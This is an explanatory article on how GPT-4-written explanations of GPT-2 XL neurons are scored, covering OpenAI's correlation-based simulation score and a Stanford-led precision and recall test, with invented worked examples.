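# Precision and Recall of GPT-4-Written Neuron Explanations on New and Constructed Inputs

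## What a neuron label claims and how it can be wrong

A neuron label is a short text, such as "days of the week", that describes the inputs that activate one unit in a neural network. Researchers write labels, or have a language model write them, to find out what the parts of a model respond to. Most papers call them explanations or descriptions.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer includes a feed-forward block, often called an MLP, whose hidden units are the neurons. Each neuron outputs one number per token, its activation. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes, the network multiplies the activation by a fixed vector belonging to the neuron and adds the result to the running state that later layers read. A large activation therefore means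 a large contribution at that token, and an activation of zero means none.

The labels discussed here concern only the input, not that contribution. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit either way.

### OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL

To label a neuron by hand, a researcher reads the texts that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI built in 2019, has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). Labeling them all at five minutes each would take about 25,600 hours, and newer models are far larger. OpenAI hoped eventually to inspect its largest models for safety problems such as dishonesty, and labeling by hand would be too slow for that.

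So OpenAI automated the labeling. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL from examples of the neuron's activations. To grade each label, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activations, and the label was scored by how closely those predictions tracked the real activations.

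OpenAI published all the labels and scores, and reported that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior, though it found most of these neurons "not very interesting". GPT-4's labels were also worse than labels written by people. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring label could do very badly on text unlike the text used to score it, because the label only describes a correlation.

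In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons drawn at random from the about 1,700 whose GPT-4-written explanations scored 0.8 or more, roughly the top 0.6%. The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50.

Much interpretability research has since moved from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions in a model's activations. A second network finds these directions by learning to rebuild the activations from a few active parts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), the companion to Shone and Dunlap's other post, lists poorly fitting automated labels among the reasons for the move away from neurons. But features need labels too, and interest in neurons has recently revived. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable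 Basis*, found neurons in newer models to be "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Shone and Dunlap use automated descriptions, along with other evidence, to choose neurons that can serve as detectors of harmful text, so a wrong description can lead them to choose the wrong detector.

### A label as a prediction

A label such as "days of the week" can be marked right or wrong once a researcher reads it as a prediction. Huang and colleagues take a label to mean that the neuron is active on an input if, and only if, the input fits the label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, likewise treated the label as a classifier in its 2024 work on labeling features. Any input has four possible outcomes, because it may or may not fit the label and the neuron may or may not be active.

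| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Label predicts active** | hit | false alarm (Type I error) |
| **Label predicts inactive** | missed activation (Type II error) | correct rejection |

Precision is the share of the label's positive predictions that come true. Recall is the share of the neuron's activations that the label covers. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, combines them in one figure:

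- precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- recall = hits / (hits + missed activations)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A label with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55.

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The example goes back to a real "don't stop" neuron found by Leo Gao, one of the researchers on the original OpenAI project. According to the credits in Bills and colleagues, he was the first to notice that the labels were too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a later OpenAI paper, reports that a label covering every "stop" got a high score even though the neuron activated only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop".

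Suppose a researcher tests the "don't" or "won't" version on 40 invented sentences. Four are commands with "don't stop", four are statements with "won't stop" ("the rain won't stop"), four are commands such as "stop the car", eight use "stop" in some other way ("the bus stop"), and twenty do not contain the word. The neuron is active on the eight sentences with "don't stop" or "won't stop". Three candidate labels perform as follows.

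| Label | Hits | False alarms | Missed activations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "stop" in a command | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"The word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers every activation but also many cases where the neuron is inactive, which lowers its precision. "'Stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Its predictions are all correct, but it misses half of what the neuron responds to. "'Stop' in a command" is both too broad and too narrow, since it includes "stop the car", where the neuron is inactive, and excludes "the rain won't stop", where it is active. This can easily happen if the person or model writing the label saw mostly commands and picked the wrong feature they had in common.

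None of the three measures counts correct rejections. This is deliberate, because a label that never predicted an activation would be right on 32 of the 40 sentences but useless.

Neither precision nor recall alone can identify the right label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show this with six animal pictures and an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. The labels "animal" and "pet" both get perfect recall, while "dog" and "pet" both get perfect precision. People usually check a label by asking whether it fits the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that the share that fits is recall, so this check would give "animal" a perfect score.

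Some neurons are nearly impossible to describe well with a short label. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The label "Korean text" might be right whenever it predicts an activation, but it would miss the other three kinds of input, so a complete label would have to list every kind.

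Reading a label as "if and only if" may ask more of it than its makers promised. OpenAI spoke of a neuron's top-activating behavior, whereas Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero. The difference matters because weak activations often fit a label less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data. Arabic script accounts for 81% of all tokens on which the feature is active, 25% of those on which it is barely active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. The label "Arabic script" therefore has a recall of 0.81 if every activation counts and 0.98 if only those above 5 do. Still, someone who reads "Arabic script" beside a feature will probably assume that it is inactive on English, and we can test that assumption only by counting weak activations too.

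### The same quantities under other names

The terms for these quantities vary between papers. The definitions above treat the label as the classifier and the neuron as the ground truth. Several groups do the reverse, treating the neuron or feature as a detector for a concept and evaluating how well it detects that concept.

The AI company Anthropic does so in its work on features. Bricken and colleagues, who work there, call a feature specific if the context is usually present when the feature is on, and sensitive if the feature is usually on when the context is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) define both as probabilities in the same sense, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use "specificity" that way too. Anthropic's sensitivity is therefore the label's precision, and its specificity is the label's recall. (Readers who know the terms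 from medicine have a further trap to avoid. There, specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, which is something else again.)

Different papers can even swap the meanings of "precision" and "recall". *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data with known features, scores each learned feature as a classifier for the true feature it matches best. Precision is then the chance that the true feature is present when the learned one fires.

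| Question | Label as classifier | Anthropic | *SynthSAEBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the concept is present, how often is the unit active? | precision | sensitivity | recall |
| When the unit is active, how often is the concept present? | recall | specificity | precision |

F1 survives the exchange, since swapping precision and recall leaves their harmonic mean as it was.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, also use "sensitivity" for how reliably a feature fires on relevant text, but they measure it without a label. They show a language model some texts that activate the feature, have the model write ten similar ones, and count how many of those also activate the feature. They avoid labels because a feature is only a learned approximation of something in the model, so if it fails to fire on text that fits its label, either the label or the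 feature may be wrong. A neuron is part of the model itself, so a mismatch can only mean that the label is wrong. Tian and colleagues measure roughly the precision that a perfect label would have, which can be high even for a feature whose actual label is poor.

### Ordinary text and constructed text

Precision also depends on which sentences are tested. If the researcher with the 40 sentences adds 80 more about bus stops and full stops, the precision of "the word 'stop'" drops from 0.40 to 0.08 and its recall stays at 1, although the neuron and the label haven't changed.

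Labels are usually tested on held-out text, meaning ordinary text that was not used to write the label. Oikarinen and colleagues insist on this separation because a label can otherwise look good merely by fitting the examples it came from. Held-out text shows how well a label does on the mix of inputs a model normally receives, including on activations that nobody thought to look for. Constructed text, which a person or a language model writes for the test, shows whether the label holds in chosen cases that may rarely appear in ordinary text.

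Held-out text often contains too few rare cases to test a label on them. Anthropic had its model Claude search 160,000 snippets, about 20 million tokens, for passages on four concepts, and did not find enough about the Golden Gate Bridge to measure that feature's sensitivity. This shortage most affects the measurement of false alarms. Hardly any randomly drawn sentence contains "stop", so a label that covers every "stop" has few chances to be wrong on a random sample. For this reason, EleutherAI calls random counterexamples a weak signal for precision.

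Constructed text has the opposite problem, since it contains only what its writer thought of. EleutherAI points out that a language model asked for sentences with "stop" might write "don't" every time and never "won't". Missed activations are even harder to find this way, because someone testing the label "Korean text" would not think to write an HTTP request. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for false alarms in sentences they built around words that fit each label, and for missed activations in a large body of existing text.

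## How OpenAI's simulation score is computed

OpenAI's method uses GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. The explainer writes a label for a neuron in GPT-2 XL, the subject model, and the simulator predicts the neuron's activations from that label.

### Writing the label

Bills and colleagues first ran a large set of short text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the set contained 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, taken at random from the model's training data. For each neuron, Bills and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token.

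*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, instead gives 50,000 excerpts, with the top 20 used for the label. The 50,000 figure may come from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which adapted OpenAI's method and used that many lines of web text. Lee and colleagues worked from OpenAI's own code, so their figures are more likely to be right. By those figures, GPT-2 XL processed 3.84 million tokens, and each label is based on one in every 12,000 excerpts.

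OpenAI chose five excerpts partly because that number scored well. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reanalyzes OpenAI's data, using more excerpts did not significantly raise the score, and using weaker activations lowered it.

GPT-4 receives each excerpt as a column of tokens with an activation beside each one. Bills and colleagues converted the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the largest activation they had recorded for that neuron and negative values become 0. Very small positive activations also round to 0, so GPT-4 cannot distinguish them from no activation. If fewer than 20% of the values are above zero, the prompt lists the tokens with nonzero values a second time.

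The prompt gives a few worked examples before the new neuron, each with a label written by a researcher. In one, the text is "the sense of togetherness in our town is strong". The neuron's activation is 3 on "together", 7 on "ness" and 1 on "town", and the label is "phrases related to community". The example labels begin with "the main thing this neuron does is find", so they call for only a neuron's main pattern.

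Lee and colleagues tested whether this layout made GPT-4's labels worse. They tried four simpler layouts, including one that gave the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. That version cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it produced clearly better labels, raising the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the scores were 0.121 and 0.124, too close to show which layout was better, so the awkward format does not seem to be why GPT-4's labels scored poorly.

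### Predicting activations from the label

For scoring, GPT-4 gets a new prompt with the label and the tokens of an excerpt, but no activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. Bills and colleagues computed the expected value from the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the eleven numbers, instead of using the single number it would write. For example, if GPT-4 assigns a probability of 0.7 to 0 and 0.3 to 8, the predicted activation is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

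Predicting activations one token at a time requires a separate run of GPT-4 for every token, which is slow, so Bills and colleagues found a way to get all the predictions in one run. In the prompt's worked examples, each token is paired with the word "unknown" up to a random point, and with its real activation after that. The switch point is unpredictable, so GPT-4 assigns some probability to the numbers at every position. For the new neuron, every token is paired with "unknown", and the researchers read the probabilities of the numbers at each position. GPT-4 bases each prediction only on the text up to that token, as GPT-2 XL does when it computes the activation.

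The method needs the simulator's probabilities, which OpenAI did not make available to outside users for GPT-4. Lee and colleagues therefore used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator, as did *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Scores from different simulators aren't directly comparable. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, compared simulators on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, keeping GPT-4's labels and the scoring excerpts the same. The average score was 0.160 with GPT-4's published predictions, 0.125 with an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers.

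### The correlation

The score is the Pearson correlation between the neuron's real activations and the predicted ones. Write a for the real activation on a token, s for the simulated one, and ā and s̄ for their averages over all tokens. Then

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

where each sum runs over every token in all the scoring excerpts together. Chen recomputed the score this way from GPT-4's stored predictions and matched the published figure on all 400 neurons.

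In this example, the invented neuron that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" also activates weakly on the next word. Each word in the sentence below counts as one token. The last two columns show the predictions a simulator might make from two different labels.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
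| They | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| won't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| at | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the label "the word 'stop'", the real activations average 1 and the predictions average 2. On the first "stop", the real value is 5 above its average and the prediction is 6 above its own, so that token adds 5 × 6 = 30 to the numerator. On the second "stop", the real value is 1 below average and the prediction is 6 above, so that token adds −1 × 6 = −6. The total over all eight tokens is 32. The squared deviations sum to 32 for the real activations and 96 for the predictions, so r = 32 / √(32 × 96) = 0.58. For the more exact label, r = 40 / √(32 × 56) = 0.94.

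The second label scores 0.94 even though neither label predicts the activation of 2 on "at". Strong activations dominate a correlation, so a label can miss many weak ones without lowering its score much. Huang and colleagues would count each of those weak activations as a miss.

The predictions also don't have to be the right size. If the simulator had predicted 4 wherever it predicted 8, both scores would be the same. Bills and colleagues wanted this property because the simulator uses a scale of 0 to 10, while each neuron has its own scale. They considered first adjusting the predictions to the neuron's scale, by matching the average and setting the spread to r times the real spread, where r is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. This adjustment accounts for r² of the variance in the real activations, the most that any linear adjustment can. But it doesn't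 change the correlation, so they could report r without making it. A label scores 1 if the neuron behaves exactly as predicted, and about 0 if the label has nothing to do with the neuron. A score of 0.8 means that the adjusted predictions account for 64% of the variance on the scoring excerpts.

### Top-and-random sampling

Huang and colleagues report that OpenAI computed each neuron's score by running the simulator on ten 64-token excerpts, or 640 tokens in total. Five were top-activating excerpts and five were random. GPT-4 had not seen any of the ten when it wrote the explanation.

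Ten random excerpts would be more like the text the model normally processes, but most neurons activate strongly only rarely. If a neuron activates strongly in one excerpt out of 1,000, ten random excerpts will contain no strong activation 99% of the time. The score would then depend on small fluctuations, and if the neuron's activation were the same on every token, the formula would divide by zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which also scores on 640 tokens, gives the same reason for top-and-random sampling and adds that random excerpts would be preferable in a large enough sample.

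Atkinson and Feucht mention a second reason for adding top-activating excerpts. Even the best short label for a polysemantic neuron may do badly on random text, so adding these excerpts let Bills and colleagues see how well their method would work if polysemanticity were not a problem.

Bills and colleagues also reported random-only scores, which were lower. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, found the same in GPT-2-style models that they trained themselves. The 12-layer model averaged 0.063 with top-and-random scoring and 0.027 with random-only scoring, and the 6-layer model averaged 0.054 and 0.031. The two scores were about equal only in the one-layer model, at 0.088 and 0.089. Bai and Ma interpret the random-only score as showing whether a neuron stays inactive on irrelevant text, and the top-and-random score as showing whether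 it activates consistently on relevant text.

Even with the more generous sampling, a score of 0.8 is exceptional. Chen's average was 0.160, and Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, with lower scores in deeper layers. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers. Bills and colleagues got much higher scores by using directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. They searched for these directions in layer 10 by repeatedly writing a label and then adjusting the direction to raise the score. The directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons, but the search directly optimized the score.

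Mixing the two kinds of excerpt lets a simulator gain some correlation merely by telling them apart, because a neuron's activations are higher on average in the top-activating excerpts than in the random ones. Chen measured this effect with a rule that ignores both the label and the words, predicting 1 for every token in the five top-activating excerpts and 0 for every other token. On the 400 neurons, the rule scored 0.227 on average and beat GPT-4's predictions on 287 of them.

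GPT-4 could not have followed this rule, since it did not know which excerpts were the top ones. But a label that gives only the general subject of the top excerpts can raise the score in the same way, without identifying the tokens on which the neuron is active. Chen therefore also computed the correlation within excerpts, after subtracting each excerpt's average from its values. This correlation averaged 0.143 for GPT-4's predictions.

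The score still depends on the labels. When Chen shuffled them, so that Jev worked from labels written for other neurons, Jev's average score fell from 0.197 to 0.017. There is also a limit to how much telling excerpts apart can raise the score. A simulator that knew the exact average activation of every excerpt, but nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.288 on a typical neuron. Labels that score 0.8 must therefore usually be right about many individual tokens, at least in these ten excerpts. The score is a poor guide to whether they also hold for related words that the excerpts don't contain.

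### How OpenAI checked the score

Bills and colleagues compared the correlation with a more direct test, which they called ablation scoring. They ran text through GPT-2 XL, replaced one neuron's activations with the simulated ones, and measured how much the model's predictions of the next token changed. If the label captures what the neuron does, the swap should make little difference. Some neurons have little effect on the output whatever their value, so the researchers needed a baseline, and they got it by replacing the activations with the neuron's average. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is

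ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the replacement, averaged over tokens and texts. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. If the simulated activations produce a divergence of 0.004 and the average produces 0.010, the ablation score is 0.6. The score is 1 if the replacement left the output unchanged, 0 if the simulated activations did no better than a constant, and negative if they did worse.

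Labels with a higher correlation also had a higher ablation score on average, so Bills and colleagues used the correlation, which takes much less computation. But the two scores agreed only loosely, and at a correlation of 0.9 the average ablation score was about 0.6 on top-and-random excerpts and 0.3 on random ones. A correlation of 0.9 accounts for 81% of the variance in a neuron's activations, so the remaining 19% evidently matters a good deal to the model's output, especially on ordinary text. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that the correlation missed some of the flaws that ablation revealed.

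The researchers also had contractors judge the labels, because a label might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that a human reader could not follow. The score would then be useless as a measure of understanding. The contractors saw the same excerpts as the simulator, both top-activating and random, with the activations marked in color. They rated and ranked five labels for each neuron by how well each captured the pattern. GPT-4 tended to write nearly the same label every time, so the researchers varied the worked examples in the prompt or asked for a numbered list of possibilities to get five different ones.

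Atkinson and Feucht report that contractors preferred the labels that scored higher. This makes it unlikely that the scores depend on some hidden code, but it can't show that a label holds on other excerpts. The contractors judged each label on the same excerpts used to score it, so they would also have missed any error that did not show up there.

The simulator is another source of error. Larger models were better simulators, but by human judgment even the best was still worse than people. A low score can therefore result from GPT-4 applying a good explanation poorly.

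### The limits OpenAI stated

OpenAI's warning about text unlike the scoring excerpts follows from this design. The excerpts used to write a label and those used to score it come from the same corpus. If two properties nearly always occur together in that corpus, a label that names the wrong one will score about as well as one that names the right one. Distinguishing between them would require either text where only one of the properties occurs or an account of how the network computes the activation. OpenAI had not attempted such an account, and The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes OpenAI's concern that the omission "could cause our understanding to generalize incorrectly".

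OpenAI also suggested that some neurons may respond to concepts people have no word for. For those neurons, a low score would reflect the limits of ordinary language, and a better explainer would not help much.

Leo Gao noticed that the labels were too broad, which is a more ordinary problem because "stop" often appears without "don't" before it in everyday text. The team tried to correct this by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise each label based on the neuron's activations on them, which raised the scores.

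## How the Stanford-led test turns a label into test sentences

OpenAI scored each label on ten excerpts of ordinary text, which may not include the cases that would expose an error. Huang and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, instead collected separate test sentences for each label. GPT-3.5 did most of the writing and sorting, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

### Labels as sets of strings

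Because GPT-2 XL processes text, Huang and colleagues take the label "years between 2000 and 2003" to refer to a set of strings rather than to four years. The set contains every way of writing something that fits the label, including "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002". The label is then a claim that the neuron is active on all of these strings and on no others. It is a false alarm if the neuron is inactive on "2001", and a missed activation if the neuron is active on "pizza".

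The set is infinite, because there are endless ways to describe a year and anyone can lengthen a string by adding something trivially true. No one can test every string in it, so Huang and colleagues use a finite concept set. For the example, they suggest just the four numerals, which they call a "partial but still robust" test. The test inputs are the concept set plus some strings outside it, such as "pizza" and "$5.75".

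The choice of test strings can change the result. Suppose a neuron responds to the tokens "2000" to "2003". "The year before 2000" means 1999, so the label excludes it, but the neuron would be active on it because it contains the token "2000". Most readers would call the label correct, yet it would make many errors on a test full of such phrases and none on a test of plain numerals. The word "between" is also ambiguous, since it may or may not include the end points. Huang and colleagues include them, and remark that explanations "often need their own explanations".

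### Sentences written to fit the label

To look for false alarms, the researchers needed sentences on which the neuron should be active if the label is right. They first prompted GPT-3.5 for 20 examples of the label, each one or two words long. They then prompted it for a coherent sentence containing each example, with asterisks around the example.

The second prompt also included an instruction for GPT-3.5 not to begin a sentence with the example. This is probably because GPT-2 XL computes the activation at each token only from the text up to that token, so a word at the start has no preceding context.

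The paper prints the output for one label, "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking". GPT-3.5's list includes "grateful", "thankful", "ignore" and "forgive", and contains "crucial" twice. Three of the twenty sentences begin with the listed word despite the instruction not to.

Five of the listed words express appreciation, ten express importance and five are about overlooking something. A neuron that was active only on the words for importance would get a precision of 0.5. If GPT-3.5 had divided its list evenly among the three ideas, the same neuron would have got about 0.33. Precision for a label that joins several ideas therefore depends partly on how many examples of each GPT-3.5 lists.

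Another difficulty is that some concepts have too few members to fill a list of 20. There are only seven days of the week, for example, so that list has to include repeats, abbreviations or phrases such as "Monday morning".

Twenty sentences also give only a rough estimate of any one label's precision. If the neuron is active on 60% of all suitable sentences, the precision measured on a random 20 will typically be off by about 0.11. These errors largely cancel out over 300 labels, or about 6,000 sentences, so the average is much more reliable.

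### Passages that activate the neuron

To find missed activations, the test starts from the neuron instead of the label. Huang and colleagues ran a large corpus through GPT-2 XL and recorded each word or phrase that activated the neuron, along with the sentence around it. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the word or phrase fitted the label. Any that did not fit counted as an activation the label had missed.

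In the paper's example, the label is "color-related words", and the twenty candidates include "green", "phoenix", "grandchildren", "north", "narrow" and "san". GPT-3.5 picked "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue". If the neuron was active on all twenty, the label's recall on this small sample would be 5/20, or 0.25.

The prompt in this example contains only the words, without the sentences they came from. That is enough for a label about colors, but not for one that depends on context, such as "stop" when it comes after "don't".

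Huang and colleagues describe the corpus only as large and do not say how many passages they kept for each label, so anyone repeating the test has to choose a corpus and a number of passages. Both the kind and the amount of text can affect the result. A neuron that responds to both colors and computer code would have few missed activations in a corpus of novels and many in a corpus of software manuals.

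### Checking GPT-3.5's work

The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling or other features of word form. GPT-3.5 processes tokens without direct access to the letters inside them, so it can easily be wrong about which words contain a given letter. For these labels, the researchers used a program that matches character patterns. To test a label such as "words beginning with 'an'", a program only has to compare the first two letters.

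Some other mistakes came from vague labels, which a word could fit on one reading but not on another. The researchers removed these ambiguous sentences along with the plainly wrong ones. This keeps arguable cases from counting as errors, but it also means that vagueness doesn't lower a label's score. The score covers only the clear cases and doesn't measure how much a reader would have to guess about the rest.

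### The formulas

Write Q for the set of test inputs, C for the concept set, and a(q) for the neuron's activation on input q. The label is exactly right on Q if, for every q in Q,

a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in C.

Let T be the set of hits, meaning the inputs in Q that are in C and have a(q) > 0. With vertical bars for the number of members in a set, Huang and colleagues define

- precision = |T| / |{q in Q : q is in C}|
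- recall = |T| / |{q in Q : a(q) > 0}|

and combine the two as F1.

An example may span several tokens. GPT-2 XL splits "magenta" into "mag" and "enta", and "doorknob" into "do", "ork" and "nob". In such cases a(q) is the highest activation on any of the tokens, so the neuron counts as active if even one token's activation is above zero. This rule is sensible because a neuron that detects a word may be active only once the word is complete. It also makes longer phrases somewhat more likely to activate a neuron by chance. A neuron active on a random 10% of tokens would be active on 27% of three-token phrases.

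Zero is a natural boundary for these neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes how each neuron computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs x·Φ(x), the GELU function. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Because this probability is always positive, the output is positive exactly when x is. When x is negative, the output is negative too, but never below about −0.17.

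As with the Arabic-script feature, counting weak activations can lower a label's recall, sometimes drastically. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines one neuron in GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model. The neuron's output is more than 0.1 away from zero on 70.9% of tokens but above 1.0 on only 11.3%. Most of its outputs cluster around 0.3, and a smaller group lies above 1.5. If about 70% of tokens count as active, a label that perfectly described only the 11.3% with the strongest outputs would have a recall of about 0.16. However, this neuron is unusual.

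Other researchers use a higher threshold for firing. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) count a neuron as firing only if its activation is more than half the highest they recorded for it. Oikarinen and colleagues count it as firing on a fixed share of inputs, such as the 5% with the highest activations. Under either rule, a label has to account only for strong activations.

Huang and colleagues also extend the test to groups of neurons with similar labels. They train a linear probe, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. The group counts as active if the total is above zero. For a single neuron with a positive weight, this is the same as replacing the activation cut-off of zero with one learned from extra sentences.

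### A worked example

Take an invented neuron with the label "color-related words". All the counts below are invented too.

GPT-3.5 lists 20 color words and writes a sentence for each. A researcher removes two of the sentences, one that uses "rose" as a verb and one about a "golden opportunity", where "golden" may not count as a color. The researcher also finds 40 passages in the corpus with a word that activates the neuron, and removes four in which that word is one like "pale" or "shiny".

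| | Sentences written for the label | Passages that activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 20 | 40 |
| Removed | 2 | 4 |
| Kept | 18 | 36 |
| Hits | 12 | 18 |
| Errors | 6 false alarms | 18 missed activations |

One of the 12 hits in the written sentences is "magenta". The activation is 0 on "mag" and 0.4 on "enta", so the highest value is 0.4 and the word counts as active. Precision is 12/18 = 0.67, recall is 18/36 = 0.50, and F1 is 0.57.

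This calculation takes precision from the written sentences and recall from the corpus passages, as Oikarinen and colleagues describe. The formulas use only one set, Q, so a reader might pool all 54 inputs instead. Of these, 36 fit the label, 48 activate the neuron, and 30 do both, so precision would be 0.83 (30/36), recall 0.63 (30/48) and F1 0.71.

The pooled precision is misleading because the corpus passages were chosen for activating the neuron, so none of them could be a false alarm. The pooled recall is misleading too, since every written sentence was meant to fit the label and none could be a missed activation. Anyone repeating the test should keep the two sets separate.

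Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining generated and existing text in this way. Tests that use only generated examples of a concept usually treat all other text as lacking it, although some of that text is bound to contain it. Having a model judge the existing passages reduces this mislabeling.

### Vague labels

The procedure assumes that someone can decide whether a string fits the label. This is hard for many of GPT-4's labels, and choosing different sentences can't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues discuss the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It might cover question marks, with periods as the main example, or "specifically" might narrow it to periods alone.

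Suppose the neuron is active only on periods. The label is then perfect on the narrow reading, but on the broad reading its precision is 0.33 in a test divided evenly among periods, question marks and exclamation marks. If the neuron is active on all three marks, the label is perfect on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading its recall is 0.33 on passages with equal numbers of each. A researcher has to choose a reading before measuring anything, and the label's wording gives no reason to prefer either.

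Many labels have this form, with a general concept followed by a narrower one. "References to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai" doesn't specify whether the neuron should activate on "Paris". "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" is worse, because "mostly" describes a proportion, so the label would be consistent with the neuron either activating or not activating on "1995".

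More than 30% of OpenAI's labels, or over 92,000, contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another label, "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'", might mean words that begin with those two letters or all words with a negative prefix, including "un-" and "in-".

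In practice, GPT-3.5 decides many of these questions, first when it lists examples and then when it judges which words fit the label. It may not apply the same standard both times, because the listing prompt calls for examples that *are* what the label describes, while the printed judging prompt calls for words "related to the definition". The looser wording probably lets some extra words count as fitting the label, which would raise recall.

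People who disagree about a phrase can ask each other what they meant. Huang and colleagues point out that readers of automatically written labels can't do this, and that it would be cumbersome for thousands of labels anyway.

### Should labels be written in a formal language?

Huang and colleagues consider limiting labels to a more precise subset of English, but readers would then need training to interpret the labels correctly, which would remove much of the advantage of using English. They suggest that an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be better, since its expressions already have exact meanings.

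Anyone can read plain-language labels, and they can describe almost anything. People use context to fill in what a short phrase leaves out, so a few words can cover a complicated pattern, but this looseness also makes a label hard to test. Foote and colleagues agree that plain-language labels can be very useful, though harder to search and compare than structured ones.

Their own alternative, published in the same month as OpenAI's labels, turns each neuron into a graph of the tokens that activate it and the earlier tokens it requires. A program can use the graph to predict activations on any text, so no one has to interpret a label. In a six-layer model, the graphs had an average precision of 0.67 and recall of 0.84 in the first layer, but 0.38 and 0.68 in the last. The graphs match exact tokens, and deeper neurons often respond to ideas that many words can express. The precision and recall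 figures come from texts that strongly activate each neuron, so they aren't comparable with those for GPT-4's labels.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise in *Semantic Regexes*. Their language has three basic elements: a "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches any form of a word, and a "field" matches anything in a category. An explainer can put these elements in sequence, list them as alternatives or restrict them to a context. A feature that responds to times followed by "p.m." is described as a field for times followed by the symbol "p.m.".

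On sparse-autoencoder features in two families of models, these descriptions were about as accurate as plain-English ones and more consistent. When the explainer described the same feature from different samples of text, it produced identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for the two plain-English methods.

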